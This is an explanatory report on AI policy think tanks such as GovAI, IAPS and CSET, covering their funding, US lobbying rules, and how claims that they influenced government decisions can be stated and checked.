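# AI policy think tanks: their influence on government and how it is assessed

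## What AI policy institutes do and who pays for them

AI policy institutes are research organisations that try to inform government policy on artificial intelligence. Their staff study questions such as how China's army buys AI, what a regulator should require of the companies that build the largest models, or how a labour ministry could measure the effect of AI on jobs. They present their findings to ministers, legislators and civil servants. Philanthropists pay for much of this work, and some institutes also take money from companies or governments. Showing that an institute changed a government's decision is much harder than showing that it wrote a report or met an official, because officials hear from many people at once and seldom record whose argument persuaded them.

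A policy institute, more often called a think tank, is a non-profit that does research to inform government decisions. It mostly picks its own questions and publishes most of its answers. Officials also hear from lobbying firms, which press for the outcomes their clients want, from campaign groups, which start from a demand and build public pressure behind it, and from companies' own policy teams. Governments have their own analysts too, who see confidential material and work on questions set by their superiors. These categories overlap. IAPS's launch statement, *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*, offered decision-makers non-public work and quick briefings alongside its published research.

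### What US tax law allows

Most American institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. These charities may lobby as long as lobbying is not a "substantial part" of their activities. Because "substantial" has no precise definition, section 501(h) lets most charities choose a limit on lobbying spending instead. The limit is 20% of the first $500,000 that the charity spends on its charitable purposes in a year, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest. It cannot exceed $1 million. A charity that spends $11.9 million a year could therefore spend about $745,000 of it on lobbying. Charities may use no more than a quarter of their limit to urge the public to contact legislators.

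The definition of lobbying matters more in practice than the percentages. It covers telling legislators or their staff what to think of a specific bill. It excludes advice that a committee has requested in writing, and studies that present the facts fully enough for readers to judge for themselves, even if those studies take a side. It also excludes advocacy on rules made by the executive branch. A researcher who asks a senator's aide to back a bill on export controls (the rules that restrict the sale abroad of listed goods, such as advanced AI chips) is lobbying, but urging the Commerce Department to rewrite those controls uses none of the allowance.

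US charities under section 501(c)(3) may not support or oppose candidates at all. Those that want to lobby without a limit often set up a sister organisation under section 501(c)(4), whose donors get no tax deduction. So an institute can truthfully say it hardly lobbies while spending most of its effort trying to change what a government does.

### Three institutes compared

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) succeeded two research groups, one started at Yale in 2016 and the other at Oxford in 2017. Allan Dafoe, then an associate professor at Oxford, founded it there in 2018, and GovAI says it has been an independent non-profit since 2021. It moved its office from Oxford to London in April 2025 and planned to open a Washington office in 2026. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its spending almost doubled in 2025. About 60% went on people and 20% on premises and equipment,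 including the one-off cost of fitting out the London office. The rest went on contractors, events and travel.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) grew out of the AI governance team at Rethink Priorities, a research charity that also works on animal welfare and global health. Rethink Priorities then served as its fiscal sponsor, providing legal status and administration. IAPS describes itself on its governance page as accountable to Rethink Priorities' board. By late 2025 the two were preparing to separate. IAPS's executive director, Jenny Marron, previously worked at the National Security Council and the State Department, according to IAPS's *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*.

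The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is part of Georgetown University in Washington. It opened in 2019 with a five-year grant of $55 million, which Good Ventures describes as money to launch a new think tank. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence agencies' research organisation. CSET now has seven teams, one of which only follows Chinese technology (CSET 2026).

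| | GovAI | IAPS | CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 2018 | 2023 | 2019 |
| Legal home | Independent non-profit | Rethink Priorities, with separation planned | Georgetown University |
| Staff | 40 full-time at the end of 2025 | No total given; 10 joined in 2025 | More than 50 full-time in August 2021 |
| Money | $11.9 million spent in 2025 | $11.5 million granted over two years from April 2025 | More than $100 million from its main funder for 2019–2025 |
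| Funders | Coefficient Giving, Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, small donors | Philanthropic organisations and individuals; none from for-profit organisations | Open Philanthropy for its first years; in 2025 Google.org, Craig Falls, Eric Schmidt, foundations and companies |
| Main subjects | Company safety practices, biological and other threats, regulation, economics of AI | AI chips, security of frontier models, AI agents, China | Chinese technology, military AI, cybersecurity, biotechnology, workforce |

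These figures are not fully comparable. GovAI counts visiting researchers among its 40. The CSET headcount comes from an August 2021 announcement, and its latest annual report gives neither staff nor budget. The IAPS review of 2025 (IAPS, 2025) lists eight major reports and ten new colleagues but gives no total for staff or spending. The best guide to the institute's size is a two-year grant of $11,510,081, or about $5.8 million a year if spent evenly, recorded on Good Ventures' page *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Its parent charity, Rethink Priorities, spent $20.4 million across all its subjects in 2024, according to its audited accounts (*Consolidated Financial Statements & Independent Auditor's Report*, 2025), but that figure only sets an upper limit on the institute's spending.

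A donor list can also omit a major funder. CSET's list for 2025 shows gifts of at least $1 million each from Craig Falls and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, and smaller gifts from Apple and the chip maker NVIDIA. Open Philanthropy, which paid for CSET's creation and which CSET named in 2021 as its main funder, does not appear under that name or its new one, Coefficient Giving. But the list covers only gifts made in 2025, so it would not show a large grant from an earlier year even if CSET were still spending it.

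### Institutes with other outlooks and other money

GovAI, IAPS and CSET all owe much of their growth to one philanthropic funder, and all three take the security risks of AI seriously. Many other bodies that advise governments on AI start from other concerns.

RAND is the largest of these institutes. It grew out of a research project for the US Air Force after the Second World War and still earns most of its revenue from government contracts, so its clients often decide what it studies. It also receives philanthropic money. A grants page from Open Philanthropy lists a $2.5 million gift to RAND in 2025 for work on emerging technology. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are Washington defence and foreign policy institutes where AI is one of many programmes. Both take money from foundations, governments and companies,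 including defence contractors.

Other institutes start from economic policy. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose supporters include technology companies, has argued for years that heavy regulation slows useful technology. The Institute for Progress, founded in 2022 and funded largely by philanthropy, wants faster scientific and industrial growth and approaches AI through immigration, energy and research policy. The Foundation for American Innovation began in 2014 as the Lincoln Network, a group that linked conservatives with Silicon Valley, and remains on the right.

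The Institute for Law & AI works more narrowly on legal questions, such as which powers an agency already has under statute, and is funded by much the same group of philanthropies as GovAI. AI Now, founded at New York University in 2017 and supported by foundations, treats the power of large technology companies as the central problem and presses for stronger rules on labour, surveillance and competition.

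AI policy institutes with different political labels sometimes work together. The Foundation for American Innovation published a GovAI researcher's paper on how the Department of Labor could study AI's effect on jobs, and a CSET researcher sat on an ITIF panel about open-source AI. Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, is also on GovAI's board, and GovAI's director of policy is an adjunct fellow at CNAS. These ties make influence harder to judge, because five institutes that recommend the same measure may have reached it separately or got it from a few people who talk to one another.

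### Two clients

Governments come to institutes because they are short of people and technical knowledge. Ben Garfinkel, who runs GovAI, writes in its annual report that decision-makers often lack basic information about what AI systems can do and a full picture of their options, and work in bodies where expertise is scarce. He has an interest in saying so, since his institute exists to fill this gap, but the gap also shows in what governments ask for. GovAI staff have given expert opinions on the scope of the EU's AI Act through the European Commission's research centre, and Lawfare's biography of Shaun Ee, an IAPS researcher, mentions work with the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing AI models. Institutes also train people and temporarily lend staff to government.

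CSET's study of Chinese military purchasing is a good example of what an institute can add. Its researchers used their Chinese and data skills to go through thousands of procurement documents, including nearly 3,000 awards of AI-related defence contracts, to find out who was selling AI to the People's Liberation Army. The suppliers included newer vendors as well as the traditional state-owned contractors, which matters to officials who decide which Chinese firms may buy American technology. CSET published the results in September 2025 and held a conference on the subject the following month, with the chairman of the House committee on China as keynote speaker. By CSET's own account, the report "informed congressional oversight efforts" on chip exports.

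The other client is the funder. A foundation with hundreds of millions of dollars to give has to choose which problems deserve the money and which organisations could use it, and it may have only a few staff for each subject. Some research charities sell advice on these choices directly. Rethink Priorities' accounts show that other non-profits paid it $1.9 million in fees in 2024, mainly for research. In 2025 it wrote a report for Open Philanthropy on whether strengthening health systems would be a promising field for grants. The report was not about AI, but the service is the same, in that an outside team does research to help a funder decide where its money would do most good.

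In AI, institutes more often give advice through published research. GovAI's researchers developed a framework for "cooperative AI", the study of how AI systems and people can work together for joint benefit. GovAI says this work led to the creation of a $15 million philanthropic foundation. If that is right, one line of research created a new source of funding for the field without a government decision.

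Officials usually get an institute's analysis free, while the funder who paid for it will never use it to draft a rule. A consultancy soon learns that its work is no good when clients stop buying it. An institute gets no such signal from officials, because they lose nothing by accepting another briefing, so its funders have to look for other evidence that the work matters.

### The funders and how a grant works

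Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder of several of these institutes. It has directed more than $4 billion across all its causes since 2014, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025). It mainly recommends grants, and most of the money has come from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is smaller. It has given about $152 million in all, including $35 million in 2025, according to a copy of its website kept by Longterm Wiki. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors on where to give.

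A grant may begin with an open call. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, asked for short expressions of interest for research, training or general support for an organisation. A member of the funder's staff then investigates the applicant, and the funder publishes a notice. In its notice of the $38.9 million grant that CSET received in August 2021, Open Philanthropy named the investigator and said that CSET staff had reviewed the page before publication. Such notices are reliable sources for a grant's amount and purpose, but weak evidence of the institute's quality.

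How an institute may spend a grant depends on the grant's type. General support can go to whatever the institute thinks best, mainly salaries and rent. IAPS's $11.5 million is general support, and Longterm Wiki's *GovAI* lists two more such grants, made to GovAI in February 2025 and together worth about $3 million. Project grants must be spent on a specific task. For example, the Rockefeller Foundation's *Georgetown University* page lists $250,000 to CSET for meetings and research on the US government's use of generative AI, to be spent between November 2023 and February 2025.

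When an institute is part of a larger organization, a grant it can spend freely may still count as restricted for its parent. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* page labels its $275,000 for CSET in 2024 "General Support/Program", which means that CSET may spend it broadly but Georgetown may not spend it on anything else. Similarly, a general grant to IAPS counts as restricted in the accounts of its parent, Rethink Priorities. Of the $18 million in gifts that Rethink Priorities recorded in 2024, 92% was restricted by purpose or time. American accounting rules also count an unconditional multi-year promise as income all at once, so income can rise sharply in a year when the work has not changed. Expenditure is therefore the safer figure for comparing institutes.

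A private foundation may not earmark a grant for lobbying, but it may give general support to a charity that lobbies within its legal limit.

It also determines what a funder can check afterwards. Rockefeller could check whether the meetings took place and whether the research on generative AI was published. Good Ventures has no comparable list of outputs for IAPS, because it funded the institute for two years and let it choose what to work on, before anyone knew which bills and rules would come up.

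## How to state a claim of influence so that it can be checked

A funder who gives general support, as Good Ventures did to IAPS, has to judge the institute by the results it later reports. The claim "The institute was influential" gives the funder nothing to check. If officials adopted a recommendation, the institute can count that as influence, and if they ignored it, the institute can reply that its work shaped the debate or will do so in time. No record of a meeting, a draft or a vote could contradict the claim, so no such record supports it much either.

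A claim of influence can be checked once it specifies who did what, which decision changed, at what stage and how, and what would have happened otherwise. In an invented example, the February draft of a bill on chip exports covers all chips above a certain price. In March an institute sends the committee's staff a memo that recommends a threshold of computing performance instead, and the May draft has a performance threshold. The institute can claim that its memo led the staff to change the definition, and that without the memo the committee would have kept the price threshold. The claim may be wrong, perhaps because the staff had already decided on the change in February or because the Commerce Department asked for it. But a sceptic knows to request the drafts, their dates and the other advice that reached the committee.

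Influence is the difference between what the government did and what it would have done without the institute's work (the counterfactual). Institutes tend to leave out the counterfactual, although the rest of the claim depends on it. Without the institute, there could have been no bill, the same bill six months later, or the same bill with a weaker definition. An institute that claims only to have improved the definition has much less to prove. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so some doubt always remains, but evidence can make a claim much more or less likely. For example, an email from early March in which the committee's staff reject a performance threshold would make the institute's claim far more believable.

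### The stage at which the difference arose

A government decision passes through several stages, and an institute can influence one without influencing the others. Each stage leaves a different kind of evidence.

| Stage | Difference an institute could make | Evidence it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Putting a problem on the agenda | Officials take up a problem they would have ignored, or take it up sooner | Hearings or inquiries that start after the research came out and use its findings, with no sign of earlier interest |
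| Supplying options | Officials consider a measure that was not among their choices | An internal options paper that lists the measure, and earlier papers that omit it |
| Wording the text | A definition, threshold or exemption changes | Dated drafts, comments on them, and unusual phrases or even mistakes that the institute's text and the law share |
| Winning the vote | A legislator or minister who would have blocked the measure lets it pass | A change of position after a briefing, or an amendment that won over a particular member |
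| Carrying it out | An agency applies the measure sooner, more strictly or by other means | Guidance, budgets, job advertisements or data collection that follow the advice |

Political scientists have good reasons for keeping these stages apart. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) reviews forty years of research on why governments take up some problems and not others. One line of that research separates an "agenda window", when a proposal is matched to a problem, from a later "decision window", when parties, vetoes and vote counts determine whether it passes. Under a 2024 revision, the first window produces only a commitment to act, and different people, mainly coalition builders, then bargain over the content. An institute whose staff can explain chip design to a committee may have a lot to offer in the first window but very little in the second.

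Public opinion can also explain why an issue reaches the agenda. Signé describes a 2024 study by the political scientist Daniel Schiff on whether social media discussion of AI shapes what Congress pays attention to. The study found that it did for AI in general and for AI's economic effects, but not for AI ethics, even though legislators were becoming more interested in ethical questions. An institute that says it put AI and jobs on the congressional agenda therefore has to show that legislators were not simply following the public. Public opinion is a weaker explanation for the interest in ethics, which makes expert influence more plausible there but does not show that any expert was responsible.

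Institutes can also influence how an agency carries out a decision that has already been made. For example, GovAI's paper on the Department of Labor responded to a mandate in the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan to better measure AI's effects on jobs. Since the paper was written to help fulfil the mandate, it cannot have caused it. Anyone claiming that the paper had influence would have to name something that the department now measures, or measures differently, and say what it would have measured otherwise.

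### What officials do with research

Even when officials clearly read an institute's report, they may have used it in ways that imply very different amounts of influence. Carol Weiss's 1979 article *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, summarised on AcaWiki, describes seven meanings of "using" research. Later writers often reduce such lists to three: research settles a decision, research slowly changes how officials think, or officials cite research to justify what they have already chosen.

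Weiss thought the first kind was rare because it requires several conditions to hold at once. Officials with authority over the matter must face a well-defined choice that depends at least partly on information. The research must give a clear answer in terms they can use, reach them while they are still deciding and not offend strong political interests. When studies did have a direct effect, she wrote, it was usually on "relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". On that view, a claim that a report settled the threshold in an export rule deserves more initial trust than a claim that it settled national policy towards China. Her evidence concerned social science, and she was pessimistic partly because social science seldom turns into a technology that others can reproduce. That reason applies less to technical work on chips or computer security, but her point about political interests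 applies there too.

Weiss thought that most social research has its effect through what she called enlightenment, in which officials absorb its concepts and general conclusions over the years, often without knowing where they came from. In a 1977 article, she argued that officials use research more to orient themselves to a problem than to solve it. This may be the largest effect that AI policy institutes have, and it is the hardest to attribute to any one of them. It would show up as a change in the questions that officials ask, across documents by several authors. Weiss also saw a drawback to enlightenment, since mistaken generalisations spread in the same way as sound ones.

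In the third kind of use, officials have already taken a position, and research becomes what Weiss called "grist to the mill". Agencies also pay for studies to deflect criticism or to borrow a well-known researcher's prestige, and legislators told researchers that they sometimes ask about research to discredit an opponent, according to the William T. Grant Foundation's *Fresh insights on measuring research use*. Research used in this way can still change an outcome. Weiss noted that findings have a better chance of influencing decisions when partisans are ready to fight for them, and the legislators often said that research helped them reach a compromise. A report that did nothing to produce a bill may have helped the bill's sponsor win over two doubtful colleagues. The institute should then claim only that the report helped persuade those colleagues.

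A footnote in a committee report could reflect any of the three kinds of use. A date is usually the most useful additional fact. If a senator called for a measure in January and an institute published its report on it in April, that report cannot have persuaded the senator to favour the measure, although it may have supplied details or helped to persuade others.

### Why the author of a proposal deserves less credit than it seems

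The best-known account of how proposals become law is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by John Kingdon, a political scientist who studied American health and transport policy. According to *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016), major policy change needs three conditions to be met at the same time. Officials must be paying attention to a problem, often because of a disaster or scandal. A workable proposal must be available. And politicians must have a motive and an opportunity to act, which a change of government can supply. Kingdon called these the problem, policy and politics streams, and he called the short period when they meet a "window of opportunity".

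The proposals usually exist before the policy window opens. Specialists develop them over years, and people put them forward partly for reasons of their own, such as keeping a job or enlarging a department, as Kingdon wrote in a passage that the University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces. He called people who invest time, reputation or money in promoting a proposal "policy entrepreneurs", and he explicitly included people in research organisations, as i2Insights' *A primer on policy entrepreneurs* notes. But he did not think that they control events, and compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave".

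Suppose a smuggling scandal pushes Congress to act on chip exports, and a bill's sponsor adopts an institute's proposal. The institute caused neither the scandal nor the willingness to act. Its influence is the difference between its proposal and whatever the sponsor would have adopted instead. That difference is small if the sponsor had three similar proposals to choose from, however original the institute's paper was, but it may be large if the only alternative was a measure that customs officers could not enforce. Kingdon's account also gives institutes a good reason to work on subjects that nobody in government is asking about, because attention can shift in days, while a workable proposal takes much longer to prepare.

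A claim of influence is weaker if it rests on having been first. Many people alter a proposal before it becomes law, a process Kingdon called "softening up", and combine it with older ideas. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Kingdon rejected the search for an idea's originator as an explanation of policy because it leads ever further back. An institute has a stronger claim if it can point to a feature of its own that survived the revisions. According to the same guide, Kingdon argued that presidents and prominent legislators mostly set the agenda, while less visible specialists mostly shape the alternatives. If he was right, institutes are more likely to have changed the options or the wording than to have made the government care about the subject.

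Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose theory built on Kingdon's, found that policy sometimes changes fast and radically, especially when an issue moves to a body with little commitment to existing policy. An outsider's proposal may then pass almost unaltered, which strengthens the claim of authorship. This could well apply to some of the new government offices that deal with AI.

Kingdon's model can be made to fit almost any success after the fact. Cairney and Jones examined 41 applications of it that a leading expert had picked as good examples and found few that engaged seriously with wider theory. They also cite a review of 311 applications, most of which used Kingdon superficially. When an institute writes "A window opened and we were ready" in an annual review, that description also fits nearly every proposal a government has adopted. The model is more useful as a source of rival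 explanations. For any claimed success, a funder can ask whether a crisis, an election or another available proposal would have produced the same result.

Companies are among those rivals. Signé reports on work from 2025 arguing that the large technology firms now operate in all three streams at once. These firms draw attention to some problems rather than others, present their own products as solutions, and pay for lobbying and research. When a bill matches both an institute's paper and a chip maker's commercial interest, it is not obvious that the paper was the cause.

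### Access, contribution and attribution in hard cases

Institutes can usually prove access, meaning contact with officials such as a briefing or an invitation to testify. The strongest claim is attribution, that one institute caused an outcome, and Kingdon's account makes it implausible for most large decisions. Contribution is a weaker claim, that the institute was one of several causes. It is often accurate, but an institute can use it to avoid being specific. "We contributed to the bill" is no easier to test than "we were influential" until the institute says what the bill would have lacked without its work.

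The most common difficulty arises when officials follow a think tank's advice but would have done the same thing without it. For example, an institute recommends a reporting rule and the ministry adopts one, but the ministry's own analysts had drafted it the previous autumn. The institute had access and gave good advice, but it had no influence unless it hastened the rule or improved its terms. The case is harder when two institutes separately give the same advice and either would have been enough. The rule would still pass without one of them, so neither gets credit in a simple comparison, even though there would have been no rule if neither had given the advice. Dividing the credit requires estimation, but it is still accurate to claim that the two institutes together changed the decision and that neither was necessary on its own.

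Advice that stops a bad proposal is hard to verify because it leaves no trace in the law. Institutes with good contacts may do some of their most valuable work this way. They can also claim to have prevented many mistakes at little risk, since officials drop most ideas without outside help. A believable claim needs evidence that officials were seriously considering the proposal, such as a draft that included it or a minister's defence of it. It also needs evidence that they dropped the proposal after the institute objected, and for the reason the institute gave. If they dropped it in the week that a coalition partner threatened to leave the government, the institute's memo probably mattered little.

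A government may also adopt an idea years later under another name. In 2025 IAPS introduced "differential access", a strategy of shaping who can use advanced AI for cybersecurity so that defenders gain more from it than attackers. Suppose that in 2029 a government requires developers to give hospitals and power companies early use of such tools and calls the scheme "trusted release". A search for IAPS's phrase would find nothing, so a checker has to look for the mechanism, and for a link between the paper and the policy, such as an official who had read the paper or a consultation response that passed the idea on. Without such a link, independent invention remains likely, because the idea of giving defenders early access is easy to think of. The longer the gap, the more people have reworked the idea and the smaller the share of influence that any one institute can reasonably claim.

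### The claims in IAPS's review of 2025

IAPS's *2025 Year in Review* (2025) is the institute's own account of its work, and it makes several claims of influence on American policy. It reports that IAPS contributed to the AI Action Plan, with recommendations "reflected in provisions on location verification and R&D priorities". Location verification means checking which country an exported chip is in, to detect smuggling. The review also says that two bills incorporated the institute's research. By its account, the Chip Security Act drew on IAPS's work on location verification, and Stop Stealing our Chips drew on its work on a proposed whistleblower programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls.

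"Reflected in" describes a resemblance between two texts. It would be true whether the plan's drafters took the provision from IAPS, both took it from a third party, or the drafters never opened IAPS's paper. "Contributed to" would be true of anyone who sent in a comment that an official read. "R&D priorities" is too broad to test, because a long list of research subjects will overlap with almost any set of recommendations.

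"Incorporating" is a stronger word, since it implies that the drafters took something from IAPS and put it into the bill, but it doesn't specify what they took. IAPS may have supplied an option, by proposing a measure that the drafters adopted. It may have helped to settle a decision, if the drafters already wanted the measure and relied on IAPS's research to satisfy themselves that it was technically possible. Or it may have had no effect on the text, if the drafters cited it in support only after they had finished. The review also refers to "real legislative impact", but a bill changes no law until Congress passes it, so the claim as worded is about what legislators wrote, not what they decided.

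| Checkable version | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| IAPS's recommendation led the Action Plan's drafters to include location verification, which they would otherwise have left out | A draft without the provision from before the advice arrived; a drafter who names IAPS unprompted; a detail found only in IAPS's text | A draft that already had it; the same advice from several other bodies or from a bill already in Congress |
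| IAPS's recommendation led the drafters to add one named research priority, or to rank it higher | A change in the list after the advice arrived; IAPS's particular definition of the subject | The same priority in earlier federal research plans; IAPS cannot say which priority it means |
| IAPS's research led the sponsors of the Chip Security Act to choose location checks over another measure, or to choose a particular kind of check | Emails in which staff ask IAPS about feasibility and then alter the draft | Sponsors who had settled on the same checks before they saw the research; a closer match with another group's proposal |
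| IAPS's proposal led the sponsors of Stop Stealing our Chips to include a whistleblower programme at BIS | The same unusual rules on who may report, to whom and with what protection or reward | An earlier proposal for the same programme; wording copied from a whistleblower scheme at another agency |

The claim about whistleblowers should be the easiest of the four to check. A whistleblower programme has many separate design features, and if IAPS's version and the bill share several that other schemes lack, chance is a poor explanation. Location verification is a more general idea, which many people could have thought of once they knew that chips were being smuggled. It appears in both the plan and a bill, but that may not mean IAPS succeeded twice. If the drafters of one took the idea from the other, IAPS persuaded at most one group of officials.

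IAPS says that it supported the plan's release with rapid analysis and an expert panel on the following day. Because both came after the plan was released, they cannot have changed its contents, though they may have affected how journalists reported the plan or how agencies read it.

In its 2025 report, GovAI mostly makes a different kind of claim, for instance that its researchers "engaged with policymakers" on the cost of building data centres in the United States. A funder could confirm most of this from calendars and published documents, and would then know that GovAI had access. IAPS's bolder wording isn't evidence that it had more influence than GovAI. IAPS could back up its claims with dated submissions and emails, but the White House and the sponsors' offices hold the early drafts that would show whether anything changed.

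## Reports, briefings and testimony, and whether they move officials

GovAI's phrase "engaged with policymakers" could mean publishing a report, having a call with a senator's aide or attending a closed roundtable. These activities reach different people at different points in a decision, and only some leave a public record. Institutes often use several of them to present the same research.

| Channel | Who receives it | When it matters most | Record it leaves |
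|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Specialists in agencies, committee staff, other researchers, journalists | Before officials have a decision to make | Public text with a date |
| Short brief | Aides and civil servants who prepare papers for someone else | While officials compare options | Public text, or a private version for one office |
| Private briefing | A few staff, sometimes the legislator or minister | While staff draft or amend a text | Calendar entries, emails, slides |
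| Closed roundtable | Ten to twenty invited people | Early, while opinions are still forming | Perhaps a date and a topic, seldom names |
| Testimony | Members of a committee or commission and their staff | During an inquiry, or when a sponsor wants support for a bill | Written statement, transcript, often video |
| Consultation reply | The officials who are writing a rule | Between the draft and the final text | The reply, and often the government's response |
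| Press coverage | Officials and their voters | When a subject is reaching the agenda, or before a close vote | Public text with a date |

Advice given closest to a decision tends to leave the least evidence. A briefing for staff who are drafting an amendment could change the text the same afternoon, and the only record might be a calendar entry. A report has a fixed date and wording, but no official may have opened it. Outsiders can therefore underestimate the influence of institutes that work mainly through briefings and overestimate the influence of those that publish a lot.

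### Written advice

Few ministers or members of Congress read long reports. Specialists and committee staff do, and everyone else relies on summaries. In December 2025, Amelia Michael, a researcher at GovAI, published a report on whether it is cheaper to build data centres in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States. She costed a hypothetical 100-megawatt centre in each country and found that the totals were similar. Energy was cheaper in America, but construction cost more and permits took longer. An official considering American firms' Gulf projects mainly needs to know that cost alone does not explain them. A two-page brief has room for that finding and perhaps one of two caveats: Michael called her estimates provisional because nobody had yet built a centre of that size in the Emirates, and her model left out the time it takes to connect a very large centre to the grid.

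Think tanks write briefs for people who have to advise someone else by a deadline, such as an aide preparing a senator for a hearing. A brief is most useful when officials have decided to act but have not yet chosen how. An aide who copies a paragraph into an internal memo often leaves out the think tank's name, so the think tank may never learn that anyone used its work.

The effect of replies to consultations is easier to trace. An American agency that makes a rule must usually publish a draft, accept comments from anyone and, when it issues the final version, explain in writing why it accepted or rejected the significant ones. A funder can then compare the draft, the institute's comments and the final text. This works less well for export controls, because Congress has exempted them from most of these requirements. The Commerce Department's rules on chip sales to China took effect in October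 2022, before the comment period had ended, so comments could affect only later revisions.

Press coverage reaches both voters and officials, whether or not the officials asked for it. It can draw a minister's attention to a subject they had ignored, but a news story rarely has enough detail for officials to settle a definition or a threshold.

### CSET's testimony on export controls

CSET's researchers have testified several times before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to study how trade with China affects American security. The commission makes recommendations to Congress but cannot pass laws or write rules, so testimony that persuades the commission may still not change policy.

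Emily Weinstein, then a CSET research fellow, testified there on 3 August 2022 about what the United States could learn from the export controls that it and its allies had placed on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. She covered export controls "at the committee's request", according to the text published by CSET (2022). She recommended that Congress create a new multilateral export control regime alongside the four existing ones, a task force on supply chain chokepoints, and a well-funded organisation to monitor foreign technology.

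Two months later, in October, the Commerce Department issued its broad controls on advanced chips and chip-making equipment. Despite the timing, Weinstein's recommendations give no reason to think she prompted these rules, although she may have affected them in some other way. None of her three recommendations asked for such controls, and she had addressed all three to Congress, while the executive branch wrote the rules. She had also warned that an approach like the one used on Russia would have very different results in China.

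In February 2025, another CSET researcher called for a new centre to monitor foreign science and technology from public sources, and noted that CSET researchers had recommended one before (Dohmen, 2025, *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*). Weinstein had asked for much the same thing two and a half years earlier. Because both texts are public, anyone can trace the recommendation from one hearing to the next and infer from its repetition that the government had probably not yet acted on it.

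Dohmen's most checkable proposal was for Congress to require the Commerce Department to work through scenarios before imposing new export controls. Her list of what these exercises should cover included possible Chinese countermeasures and the cost to American and allied firms. She also wanted the department to assess each control regularly after it took effect. If a later law requires both steps with a similar list, it will be worth investigating whether CSET influenced it.

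People who disagree can find support in the same testimony. Dohmen thought that the export controls would do little to slow the modernisation of China's armed forces, partly because most weapons use older chips that the controls do not cover. She thought that controls on chip-making equipment were probably more effective than those on the chips themselves. A critic of export controls could quote the first judgement and a supporter the second, without either changing their mind. Committees also sometimes choose a witness because their staff already know and like what the witness will say, so an invitation may result from agreement that already existed.

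Much of what Dohmen told the commission came from a report on the Chinese Academy of Sciences that she and three colleagues had published in October 2024. She states in her first footnote that the opinions are her own and do not represent CSET. Researchers often add such a disclaimer, but an institute that does not endorse a recommendation at a hearing should be careful about claiming credit for it later.

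### GovAI's closed events in 2025

People speak more freely when nobody can quote them. An official can admit that they don't understand a technical question, and a researcher can criticise a company that might later employ them. Many closed meetings therefore follow the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it or who else was there.

GovAI held at least two events on these terms in 2025. On 7 February it hosted a reception in Paris, alongside an international AI summit, on how outside bodies could improve AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out the risks the companies will not accept. On 11 September it held a roundtable in the UK with the British Foreign Policy Group, where 10 to 15 experts discussed Britain's international AI partnerships and whether the country could mediate between the United States and China.

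A "closed roundtable" listed in an annual report may include few civil servants, though a funder might assume it was full of them. GovAI describes its Paris guests as experts from academia and research organisations, and says the September meeting was meant to inform research. Officials may have attended too, and the rule would keep their names out of the report. But by GovAI's description, researchers were mainly gathering views from other experts, and any effect on government would have to come from what they wrote or said later.

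The clearest contact with government came at an event in GovAI's London office on 10 November, two years after the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The speakers included Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI and online safety, and Jade Leung, who advises the prime minister on AI and is chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Persuading two people with real authority to come to its office is good evidence of GovAI's access. But they came to present their own views, and whether the minister left with a new idea depends on the conversations around the talk.

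An institute can record such conversations without breaking a confidence by noting the date, the question an official asked and what happened next, but not the official's name. A request for a follow-up memo is better evidence than attendance, because officials who ask for more work have to find time to read it. GovAI reports that its researchers received a growing number of requests for expert input in 2025, from AI companies as well as governments. A funder would learn more from details of a few of those requests than from the guest lists.

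### Experiments on policymakers

None of these examples shows what officials would have done without the advice. The best way to find out is to choose at random which officials receive advice. Very few researchers have managed this with real policymakers, and one of the experiments was about AI.

In late 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, Schiff and Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislators' offices (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023). Each legislator received one of six messages, chosen at random, with an invitation to a webinar about AI that December. Each message combined one of three kinds of content with one of two framings, either economic and technological competition or ethics.

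In Schiff and Schiff's experiment, some legislators received neutral facts with a fact sheet. Others received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. The control group received only background on the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether anyone in the office clicked on the fact sheet or story, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control message, and stories raised it by 34%. They concluded that stories worked as well as expert information, which surprised them in a technical field. The ethical framing did as well as the economic one, regardless of the legislator's party.

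Both percentages are relative to the control group, so their practical meaning depends on how many offices would have responded anyway. If 2% of control offices had engaged, a 28% increase would raise the rate to about 2.6%, or one more office for every 180 emails. If 20% had engaged, the same increase would mean one more for every 18. These rates are invented for illustration, but readers can't tell how large the effect was in absolute terms from the 28% alone. Sending an email costs almost nothing, so even the smaller effect might be worthwhile.

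The experiment's measure of engagement is also weak evidence of influence. An aide who opened a fact sheet out of curiosity counted as engaged, even if the legislator never heard about it, and engagement did not require anyone to vote, draft a bill or change an opinion. Part of the increase may reflect a more attractive link, since a fact sheet or a story about an arrest offers more than an organisation's home page. The experiment does show that a message's content affects whether an office looks at it.

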